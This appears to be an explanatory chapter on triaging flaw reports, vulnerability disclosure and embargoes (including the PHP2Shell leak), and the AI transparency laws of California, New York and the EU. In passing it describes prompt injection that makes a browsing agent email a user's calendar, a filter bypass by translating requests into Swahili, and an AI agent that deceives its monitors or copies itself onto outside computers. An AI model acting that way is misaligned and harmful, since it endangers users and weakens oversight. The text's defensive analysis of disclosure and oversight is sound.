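A good reputation is more useful than a bad one for sorting reports. Five people earned 44 of the first 69 rewards curl paid, so a fast queue for them would have sped up nearly two-thirds of the rewarded reports. But the other 25 rewards went to 22 people, so the slower queue would still have needed careful readers.

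In automatic reproduction, the filer supplies a script, and the receiver runs it on an isolated computer to see whether the weakness appears. This would have caught the report about the nonexistent function, which included convincing debugging output. curl does something similar with proposed code changes, which must pass about 200 automated checks before a person reviews them.

A script can demonstrate behavior that isn't a flaw. In May 2026, someone used Anthropic's Mythos model to scan curl's code, and the resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one. Of the other four, three described limits that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. An automatic test might well have passed all five.

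Automatic reproduction is the best of these filters to adopt first because it doesn't depend on the filer's money or history. Reviewers should use it to choose which reports to read first, but not to reject any unread, because a witness to a dangerous conversation may have only a screenshot, and some flaws are too dangerous to reproduce.

### Why AI flaws are harder to sort

A software bug often appears every time someone repeats the same steps, but an AI model can give a different answer each time. OpenAI's public safety program requires attacks that hijack an agent with planted text to work at least half the time, but a short test of whether an attack meets that threshold can easily give the wrong result.

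Suppose staff try the researcher's hidden text 20 times and accept the report if the attack works at least ten times. An attack that really works 40% of the time would pass about 24% of these tests, and one that works 60% of the time would fail about 13%. With 100 attempts and the same 50% cutoff, those errors fall to about 3% and 2%. Someone also has to judge every answer, and an AI model given that job can make mistakes.

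A 50% rule suits a reward program but would be a bad way to decide what to fix. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 similar conversations and has a million of them a day, it gives that advice 1,000 times a day. Staff who try the prompt 20 times have only a 2% chance of seeing the problem, and they would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. The lab should therefore search its records for similar cases before rejecting a report of a rare but serious flaw.

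Severity is also harder to agree on. Software researchers often rate their findings higher than the maintainers do, but they can sometimes appeal to a third party. In February 2026, curl learned that a researcher had appealed its refusal to list a bug as a vulnerability. The appeal went to MITRE, a nonprofit that helps run the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. The bug affected only a type of web address that hardly anyone uses. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times and sided with curl in June.

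An AI lab and a researcher may disagree about something more basic, such as whether a model's answer is dangerous. If a model explains how to make a poison, the danger depends on who is asking and how much the answer adds to what a search engine would find. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that produce only easily found information, but an explanation that combines 20 public facts may help a beginner more than any one of them. Under Anthropic's policy, Anthropic alone decides whether a vulnerability exists. An outside reviewer would be useful, especially when fixing the flaw would delay a release.

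Programmers can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines of code and adding a test to catch it if it returns. A lab can retrain its model or add a filter to stop the calendar attack, but a reworded version may still work. Suppose the original wording now succeeds 2% of the time and a new one succeeds 40%. The lab could call the new wording a duplicate, but the user would still be in danger. If the lab instead treated every rewording as a new flaw, one researcher could file hundreds of paid reports about the same weakness.

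The lab can avoid both problems by grouping the variations into one case and testing them together. It could pay once for the flaw and add a smaller reward for a wording that defeats the fix. Before closing the case, it should test wordings that it didn't use to develop the fix and check that the model still answers harmless requests. It should repeat these tests on each new version of the model, since later training can bring an old flaw back.

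## Keeping flaw details from attackers

A confirmed flaw report is dangerous until the lab fixes the flaw, because it explains how to cause the harm. For example, if staff confirm that a piece of hidden text makes a browsing agent email a user's calendar to a stranger, anyone with a copy of the report can use that text to steal calendars. But the lab's engineers need the report to repair the agent, and other companies with similar agents need it to protect their own users.

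### From private notice to publication

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure controls who learns of a flaw and when. It usually goes like this:

1. The finder privately sends the maker a technical description of the flaw.
2. The maker acknowledges the report and checks it.
3. The maker prepares a fix. It may warn other companies that need time to get ready, under an embargo, a period in which those told of the flaw agree to keep it secret.
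4. The maker releases the fix.
5. The finder publishes the details, either after the fix or when a deadline runs out, commonly 90 days after the first notice.

Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, publishes its rules for disclosing them. If the maker releases a fix within 90 days of the report, the team waits until 30 days after the fix to publish details, so that users have time to install it. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes the details then, unless the maker commits to releasing a fix within 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker has seven days to fix it instead of 90. For example, if a researcher reported the calendar flaw on March 1 and the lab fixed it on April 10, the details would come out on May 10. If the lab did nothing, they would come out on May 30.

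In 2025 Google Project Zero began announcing, about a week after each report, which company received it, which product it concerns and when the deadline expires (Willis, 2025). For example, *Reporting Transparency* lists a report about macOS that Apple received on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027. An attacker gains little from learning that macOS has another flaw. An AI lab could publish the same kind of list, and outsiders would then notice if a report sat untouched for months.

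### Why the maker gets a deadline

A maker that delays fixing a flaw saves its engineers' time, and the users at risk don't know enough to complain. For more than a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers reported flaws without giving makers fixed deadlines. The team says many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed.

Deadlines seem to have changed that. Of 1,927 flaws the team reported between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the 14-day extension. The team published the remaining 60 without a fix. These are the team's own figures, and a company may respond faster to Google than to a student. Software makers also got better at security over those years for other reasons. Still, the improvement is large, and deadlines are an obvious reason for it.

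Critics usually object that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Project Zero replies that it rarely publishes unfixed flaws, and that a report typically covers only one part of what a real attack needs. Anyone skilled enough to supply the other parts could probably have found another way in.

That reply is weaker now that AI can do much of the remaining work. Volker Dusch of the PHP Foundation, which supports a widely used programming language, said in Barnes (2026), *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, that people can now study a fix and turn it into an attack much faster than before. The 30-day wait after a fix therefore protects users less than it used to. But AI also helps attackers find unpublished flaws, so letting makers keep flaws secret for longer would not solve the problem.

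### Why the list of recipients stays short

Suppose a maker tells $n$ companies about a flaw, and each has a chance $p$ of leaking it before the fix is out. The chance that they all keep the secret is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1%, telling five companies creates a 4.9% chance of a leak, and telling 100 creates a 63% chance.

The length of the embargo matters as much as the number of recipients. If each company has a 1% chance of leaking over a ten-week embargo, its chance is about 0.1% a week. Telling 100 companies at the start requires 1,000 company-weeks of secrecy and carries a 63% chance of a leak. Telling five at the start and the other 95 only for the last week reduces this to 145 company-weeks and a chance of about 13.5%.

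The formula assumes that every company is equally careful and that leaks are independent. In practice one careless company can be a bigger risk than the other 99, and a rumor from one source can prompt others to talk.

Project Zero refuses by default to share its reports with third parties. It found that embargo lists led to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about who could join. That policy suits a maker that can update its users directly, as Apple can. But the PHP project publishes source code, and most people get PHP from other organizations that package it, such as Debian and Red Hat. If none of them had a fix ready on release day, attackers could study PHP's published fix while most websites waited for a packaged one.

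### How the PHP secret got out

PHP runs on about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its developers fixed two flaws that could let an attacker take over a server.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer saw the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024. Nobody could show a working attack at the time, and every proposed fix risked breaking other software. The security team needed consensus to choose a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this a "structural failure". Nobody outside the project had reported the flaw, so the team had no deadline for deciding.

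On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and Wiz reported it 13 days later. The developers planned to release the fix on October 22. By then, close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo, according to Nils Adermann, a foundation board member quoted in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026).

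It failed in several places on October 20:

- A user of the forum Hacker News posted about the flaws. The user later apologized and explained that a contact had said there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.
- Calif accidentally published a video of the attack. It soon deleted the video, but copies spread, as TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reports.
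- The security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, quotes the firm acknowledging that everyone was meant to wait until Thursday.

PHP moved its release up to 14:00 UTC the next day, but at 07:41 that morning Chainguard, a company that distributes secure versions of open-source software, published the fix on its own.

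Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision, saying that other vendors had confirmed attacks and that the disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case. Chainguard had also found the flaw itself in one night, using an AI model and a basic prompt. Adermann replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had confirmed a successful attack. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17, before the public leak, but those attempts may have failed.

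Barnes argues that if probing were enough to end an embargo, no embargo would last, because someone is always probing. That is a good reason to require stronger evidence before ending one. Lorenc's third point is harder to dismiss, because if one company could find the flaw overnight, the embargo was hiding it from fewer attackers than its organizers might have hoped. Even so, publishing six hours early protected Chainguard's users but let attackers study a fix before everyone else had one. An embargo agreement should specify what evidence ends the embargo early and who decides.

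The damage was smaller than many people feared. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that a wave of mass hacks was largely averted.

None of the people who revealed the secret appear to have wanted to help attackers, so screening recipients for bad intentions would not have stopped them. Putting the embargo's terms at the top of every message might have prevented the forum post, if the contact had seen the message. The developers' best protection was having a fix they could release a day early.

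### Microsoft's partner program

In July 2025 attackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization. The victims included the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese government, which denied involvement.

Suspicion fell on the Microsoft Active Protections Program, which gives security companies early details of flaws so that they can protect their customers. It has about 100 members, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025). teiss' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that Microsoft notified members about the SharePoint flaws on June 24, July 3 and July 7, and first saw attempted attacks on July 7. Dustin Childs, who handles flaw reports at the security company Trend Micro, thought someone in the program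 had most likely used the information to build the attack. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* adds that Childs said most of the attack traffic came from China.

This evidence is circumstantial. The program sends notices shortly before Microsoft releases its fixes, so any attack that begins around the release date will follow a notice, even if no member leaked it. The program's history makes a leak more plausible. In 2012 Microsoft accused a Chinese member of breaking its confidentiality agreement, and in 2021 it suspected at least two others of leaking flaws in its email servers. Microsoft investigated the SharePoint case but did not publish its findings. A spokesperson said there were "multiple working theories on the cause", according to Claims Journal (2025).

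Microsoft changed the program anyway. Members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government no longer receive code demonstrating a flaw. Instead, they get a general written description when the fix is released. This ends their advance access without requiring Microsoft to prove who leaked. The drawback is that honest companies in those countries, and their customers, get protection later.

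### Laws that send flaws to governments

A 2021 Chinese law requires companies to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of finding it. Critics fear that state hackers can then use the flaw before the product's maker has fixed it. A company under this law can't honestly promise to keep a flaw secret from the state, however careful its staff are. A lab should therefore ask what a recipient must report, and to whom, before sharing anything.

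The EU also has a short reporting deadline, but for fewer flaws. Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report a flaw if they learn that attackers are actively using it. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

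While lawmakers were debating the act, dozens of security experts objected that it would give government agencies a running list of unfixed flaws. Spies or criminals could steal the list, and a government could use the flaws for surveillance. The objection is weaker here than against China's rule, because in every EU case at least one attacker already knows the flaw. But a flaw that one group is quietly using would do far more damage if 50 groups had it. A regulator can reduce the risk by first asking only for the product, the severity and any steps users can take, and leaving the technical details with the maker until a fix exists.

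Criminals can exploit a reporting duty. In November 2023 the ransomware group AlphV, which steals data and demands payment, claimed to have hacked MeridianLink, a US company that makes software for lenders. It then complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that MeridianLink had not disclosed the breach within four business days. The rule it cited did not take effect until December, and the four days start only when a company decides that an incident is important to investors.

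The complaint was legally useless, but it was easy to file and put public pressure on the victim. Penalties for abusive filing would do little to deter extortionists. A company can remove most of this leverage by promptly reporting serious incidents itself. The regulator should still read tips from criminals, who may be telling the truth about a breach the company is hiding.

### More flaws than maintainers can fix

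Project Zero reported 2,131 flaws under its 90-day rule in about 11 years. AI has made finding flaws much faster. Barnes reports that in October 2026 Lorenc said Chainguard had been working through hundreds of disclosures every day for three months. The PHP Foundation says the PHP security team also receives far more reports because of AI. AI tools help the team check and group the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every fix. Between July 1 and mid-October, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

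A 90-day deadline works badly when reports arrive faster than anyone can fix them. Suppose a project receives 50 valid reports a week and fixes 20, in order of arrival. A flaw reported in week 4 is fixed in week 10, but one reported in week 9 waits until about week 22, more than 90 days later. Every later report also misses the deadline, and a finder who kept strictly to the rule would soon publish dozens of unfixed flaws a week.

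Longer deadlines would only let the number of unfixed flaws grow. Finders can help more by reporting the most serious flaws first and sending a tested fix with each one, as Project Zero's researchers often do. They could also slow their reports to a rate the project can handle. But a lab that holds back 3,000 flaws creates its own central store for attackers to target, so it should look for fewer flaws in projects that can't keep up, or pay for more maintainers.

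Fast fixes can also be incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP patched seven more critical flaws in November and that one of those patches completed an October fix.

### Flaws in AI models

Unlike the PHP project, an AI lab can fix its model for every user at once if the model runs only on computers the lab controls. It doesn't need to warn dozens of distributors, and outsiders can't study the fix as easily as they can study published code. A 30-day wait for users to install an update therefore makes little sense. But if the lab has released the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, it can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

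A method that gets past one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models too, so a lab that publishes the details after fixing its own model could expose users of the others. The lab often has to warn its competitors instead. If five other labs need to know and each has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of a leak is about 5%, which is usually worth accepting. The warning should describe the flaw and how to test for it. It doesn't need to explain the lab's filters or training methods, which competitors would like to learn for other reasons.

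Fixes for models are often partial, so "after the fix" is not a clear date for publishing. A finder and a lab could agree in advance on a success rate that counts as fixed. Once the model meets that standard or the 90-day deadline passes, the finder could publish the kind of flaw, the models it affected and how well the fix works, but give the exact method only to researchers who need it. The public could then judge the lab's response without getting an attack method that still sometimes works.

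### The unnamed weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at the two labs had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The labs disclosed what they knew in stages.

| Who learned | What they learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| US government | The weaknesses | "Promptly" after discovery, on dates the labs withhold |
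| Public | US companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use | December 2 |
| Public | Which labs, that the weaknesses are mathematical, and that newer US standards are unaffected | December 5 |
| Nobody outside a restricted group | The algorithms and the methods | No date set |

Cryptographers designed the newer, post-quantum standards to resist quantum computers. Both labs plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

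A 90-day deadline would be a poor fit here because programmers can't patch a weakness in the mathematics as they would a software mistake. Everyone has to replace the affected method, which can take large organizations years. Ninety days after the joint statement is early March, when the two labs may still be switching their own systems. But setting a date to decide what to publish next, even if the decision was to wait, would at least have kept the secrecy from becoming permanent by default.

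Telling a government first also carries a risk. The National Security Agency, one of the bodies behind the December 2 warning, protects US networks but also intercepts foreign communications, so it can benefit from flaws that others haven't fixed. The warning suggests that the agency didn't want to keep the flaws it described secret, but outsiders can't tell whether it had already used them.

The staged release also confused people about how serious the danger was. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two notices from December 2. In one, the agency alone called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if the danger is serious but will take time to arrive. Readers couldn't check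 this because they had no details.

Outsiders could verify very little. Cryptographers can keep testing the newer standards, which are public, and anyone can later see whether the labs switch on time. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. That confirmation is useful, but it came from another government with its own intelligence interests.

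The labs could have made later checking easier, without revealing the weaknesses, by including a hash in the joint statement. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. A lab can publish the string now and the document later, and anyone can then run the function again to confirm that the document hasn't changed. The lab should add random text to the document before hashing it, so that nobody can identify the contents by guessing, and should choose a hash function that its own findings don't weaken.

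A hash would show only that the labs had not rewritten their findings. To check whether the findings were correct, the labs could have shown them to a few independent cryptographers under embargo and published the reviewers' names and conclusions. If each reviewer had a 1% chance of leaking the findings, three reviewers would have added at most about three percentage points to the risk of a leak.

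## What AI laws make public and what only regulators see

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves how much to tell the public about the weaknesses they found in cryptography. Laws in California, New York and the EU now partly determine what labs disclose about the dangers of the models they build. Each law requires labs to publish some information and report some only to a regulator, and lets them keep the rest private.

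California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026, and New York has copied much of it. SB 53 covers "frontier developers", which train models using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as the release of a biological weapon.

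| Information | Who gets it under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Safety framework, and a report on each new model | Everyone, with redactions |
| Catastrophic risks from using models inside the lab | California's Office of Emergency Services, in summary |
| Critical safety incidents | The same office |
| The redacted passages | Nobody outside the lab, unless an investigator demands them |

### What the public gets

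A large developer must explain in its framework, among other things, how it tests for catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Its report on each new model must summarize the risk assessments and their results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved.

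Everyone gets the same text, so nobody has to judge who is asking. Rivals get no extra information, and staff can answer a vexatious filer with a link. But dangerous people can read the text too, so the law allows redactions. A developer may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction, and keep the original for five years.

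Suppose a lab's draft framework states that its biology filter works in English, French and Chinese but not Swahili. An attacker could get past the filter by translating requests into Swahili. The lab could instead publish that the filter "covers several languages" and note that it removed the list because attackers could use it. A researcher would still know that the filter has limits and could test other languages. But the lab could use the same note to hide that it had known about the gap for a year and done nothing.

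Trade secrecy is the easiest of these grounds to interpret broadly. According to *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), even the fact that a lab is pursuing a particular capability can be a trade secret if the lab treats it as one and rivals would profit from knowing.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The ban covers unpublished statements too. A large lab could face a penalty if an employee answers a researcher's email carelessly, but not if the employee ignores it, so the rule gives labs another reason to stay silent.

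### What only the state gets

Every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. Only staff with a specific need to know may see these summaries. The summaries, incident reports and reports from the developer's employees are all exempt from California's public records law, so a competitor can't get them by filing a records request.

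These rules protect the information well from competitors and attackers, but they also keep it from researchers and journalists. Nobody outside government can compare what a lab tells the state about its internal models with what it tells the public. The legislature said that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep a recent report secret, but it is weaker when the report is about a model retired four years ago, and the exemption has no end date.

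SB 53 lets the office or the state's attorney general pass incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, federal bodies and other state agencies. The sender must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the law sets no conditions on how recipients store the copies.

The office will also miss some serious events, because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so under that definition a lab would not have to report that criminals had stolen its most dangerous model until someone was hurt.

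### Reports and questions from outsiders

The California Office of Emergency Services' page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where the public can also file incident reports confidentially. The form must ask for the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model.

Under the law, the office must review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public. This discretion is a strong defense against vexatious filers, because even ten thousand machine-written reports create no duty to read any of them. A rival also can't use a report to delay a competitor's release, because no clause makes a release wait for a review.

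That protection works against honest witnesses, because few outsiders could show that an incident meets the legal definition. They would rarely know whether a lab had lost control of a model or whether the model had deceived the people monitoring it. A customer who notices an AI agent copying itself onto outside computers may have no evidence that anyone was hurt, but the office would still want to know. The state's yearly totals would also omit any report that nobody reads, since they cover only incidents the office has reviewed.

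The office could keep most of the protection by skimming every public report without promising to investigate it. At two minutes each, 200 reports a week would take less than seven hours. If too many arrived to skim, the office could read a random sample and publish the number left unread.

The law protects inquiries to the labs even less than reports to the state. When a developer releases a model, it must publish a way for "a natural person" to communicate with it, but the law doesn't require it to answer. An address that only sends automatic replies would apparently comply. Neither attackers nor honest researchers would learn anything from such an address, and the lab could handle a flood of messages with almost no effort. The labs that Stein-Perlman emailed in 2024 could already receive questions, and the law doesn't make them any more likely to reply.

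Employees get better treatment than outside filers. Large developers must give staff who handle safety risks an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. A lab could send outside filers a shorter update. A monthly note that the lab is still investigating would give an attacker very little information, and it would show a researcher that someone had read the report.

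### New York's version

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires the same frameworks and model reports as California's law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Like California's law, it also allows redactions on the same grounds and requires developers to keep the originals for five years, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

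The differences are mostly in dealings between the lab and the state. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes the new rules, which a new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the lab has good reason to believe one occurred |
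| Different schedule for internal-use summaries | The lab chooses it | The office must agree to it |
| Weighing trade secrets before sharing reports | Required | Optional |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's office can share reports more freely than California's, but New York's records law expressly exempts the copies it passes to other government bodies from public disclosure. Both states let their offices accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of their own. New York would still require the lab to send it a copy of each report. California's law has no such requirement, so the state could stop receiving reports if the federal government adopted a suitable rule and California accepted it.

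Neither state lets private parties sue labs for breaking these transparency rules. This prevents lawsuits filed in the hope of a settlement, but it also means a researcher who suspects an unjustified redaction has to persuade the state to act.

### The EU's fuller copy for regulators

The EU's regulator gets more information than California's, but the public may get less. Labs that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to give the AI Office their frameworks and model reports, unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. They publish summaries of these documents only when needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information or anything that would weaken a safeguard. Europeans can find some of the missing information in what the same labs publish online for California.

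Charnock and colleagues note that the model reports must also cover how a lab uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. European officials can therefore read about this internal use alongside the lab's account of the model's dangers.

A regulator with complete documents is a more attractive target for thieves. The AI Act requires authorities to keep what they receive confidential and secure, and to delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion limits what a thief can take, but an official investigating an old model may have to ask the lab for the file again.

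The code gives labs two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on its severity. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, even if no one has been hurt. This closes the gap in California's definition, but only for labs that sign the code or choose to meet its standard.

### Who checks a redaction

Under the EU's code, an official can compare a lab's full report with its public summary. California's SB 53 doesn't require labs to send their originals to the state or show them to officials on request. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a document with unnecessary redactions is arguably not compliant, but the attorney general would first need some reason to suspect that the redactions were unnecessary. New York's original RAISE Act would have let the state's attorney general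 see unredacted safety plans, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, before legislators rewrote the law to align it with California's.

Suppose a lab expects to lose $5 million in business if it admits that a safeguard failed its own tests, so it removes the result as a trade secret. With a 2% chance of a $1 million penalty, its expected fine is $20,000. Tripling the penalty would raise that to only $60,000. Raising the chance of discovery would deter the lab more, because a lab that gets caught loses the business anyway and looks dishonest.

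Officials could check whether redactions are justified with little work by reading a random sample. If a framework contains 40 redactions and eight are unjustified, an official who reads ten chosen at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one unjustified redaction. The other 30 redacted passages never leave the lab, so the check adds less risk of a leak than sending over the whole document.

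Hattingh proposed a fuller procedure in 2025, when these laws were still bills. The lab would submit its redactions with reasons, the attorney general would assess them, and the lab could answer objections or offer different wording before publishing a corrected version. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already allow challenges to secrecy claims, and members of the public can petition for a challenge. A competitor might petition against an AI lab's redactions to try to learn its secrets. But it would see the hidden text only if the regulator found the redaction unjustified, and reviewing each redaction only once would limit the work from repeat petitions.

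A valid redaction can still hide something important, and checking would not prevent that. Hattingh would therefore forbid trade-secret redactions of information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk or the lab's plan for managing it. A lab could still remove details that would help an attacker. Some laws and bills contain similar limits. For example, a proposed federal law on AI liability would let labs that want its legal protection redact trade secrets only if the secrets are unrelated to the product's safety.

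Hattingh describes the hard case, where a lab invents an efficient safety test that rivals could copy as soon as they heard the basic idea. Publishing the test would reduce the incentive to invent the next one. Other labs might also become safer by copying it, but that would benefit the public rather than the inventor. Showing the test to the regulator and publishing only its results seems the better compromise.

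Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that companies use trade secrecy to hide choices that serve themselves at the public's expense. They focus on systems that make decisions about people, such as software that screens job applicants, and propose using published error rates to decide which secrecy claims to examine first. A company with suspicious error patterns would have to justify its secrecy or disclose more.

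A lab could publish the overall share of dangerous requests that its safety filter misses, and give a table of failures by language only to the regulator. The overall share would reveal little to an attacker, but the table would show which languages, such as Swahili, the filter handles worst.

A dispute over a redaction doesn't have to become public, since an attorney general could question a lab privately and accept a corrected document. The public dispute over trade secrets has been about a different California law, which has no redaction clause.

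### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law lists 12 topics for the summary, including the data's sources or owners, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The law took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers models released since 2022. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on December 29, 2025 and posted a brief summary the next day.

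xAI argues that the law takes its property without paying for it. This argument rests on a 1984 case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, about pesticide data that a company had given to the US government. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Publishing data that Monsanto had supplied under a promise of secrecy would be a taking, but publishing data it supplied when no such promise existed would not. Courts therefore ask whether a company could reasonably expect secrecy when it invested in the information, as well as how much disclosure would cost the company and what public purpose it would serve.

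The law applies back to 2022, which helps xAI argue that it couldn't reasonably have expected to make these disclosures. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that a company can avoid a new rule by staying out of California but can't withdraw a model it has already released there. But California has long required disclosures about products such as pesticides and cookware, and no tradition protected summaries of AI training data. Hattingh doubts that a company could reasonably have expected a new industry to stay unregulated.

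The other main reply is that a vague summary doesn't reveal a secret. A lab with a new method for filtering data can say it filters data without explaining how. OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries that Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls high-level and general. If the state accepts those, xAI would have to show why a similar summary would hurt it more than its competitors.

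xAI answers that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. This is plausible for specific sources. If a lab named an archive of engineering manuals it had licensed, a rival could license the same archive the next day. The phrase "licensed technical documents" would reveal much less, but it would also be less useful to the public. An engineer who wrote one of the manuals couldn't tell from it whether the lab had used them. The statute doesn't say how specific a summary must be, so much of the case depends on a level of detail that nobody has yet fixed.

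On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to stop California from enforcing its AI training data law against xAI while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI had described what AI companies in general might keep secret, but had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. The judge therefore couldn't tell whether the law would expose any trade secret. xAI may be able to fix this later by giving the court more detail, which a judge can keep out of the public file.

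xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Bernal thought that the summaries were probably commercial speech, which governments can regulate more easily than other speech, because they help people choose between products. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but a company needs to show that it is likely to win before a judge will suspend a law.

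The appeals court heard the case on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28, so xAI must still comply. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

The outcome matters for SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly because of the argument about speech. Both laws allow redactions, so labs have little basis for claiming that the state has taken their trade secrets. But a lab can object to being made to speak even if it has no trade secret to protect. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, warn that a win for xAI on this point would become a "roadmap" for attacking other AI transparency laws. They filed a brief supporting California, which gives them a reason to stress the stakes, but Sokhansanj also thinks xAI's arguments could extend to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Hattingh expects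 these two laws to be safer from such challenges because preventing mass deaths is a stronger public purpose than informing customers.

The redaction clauses may also make it harder for states to require disclosure later. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. No official had promised the companies secrecy, but the court found that the law's long history of protecting such information was enough for them to expect it. If states let AI labs redact trade secrets for ten years and then try to stop them, labs could make the same argument. Hattingh therefore wants legislatures to add the public-interest limit early, before labs can claim to have relied on its absence.

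### Proposals for deciding who sees what

A law that names whole documents, such as frameworks and incident reports, decides too little, because one document can contain both harmless and dangerous details. Charnock and colleagues sort the facts inside the documents instead. They begin with four questions about models used inside a lab that they think offer large benefits at little risk:

- Which worrying behaviors does the lab watch for, and how would it respond?
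- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safety measures are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

For more sensitive facts, the proposal would give the public less detail or a later release. The public could see whether internal use of computing power is growing, while evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements see the actual hours. A lab could tell regulators immediately that an internal model belongs to a new family, then tell the public after a short delay. Labs would provide updates at least every 90 days. They have already done much of the writing, because they could publish redacted versions of the quarterly summaries they send to California.

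Publication can also discourage a lab from looking for problems, because a manager who knows that test results will be public has a reason not to run the test. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidential reviews by outsiders for findings that would embarrass a lab, though the public then has to trust the reviewers.

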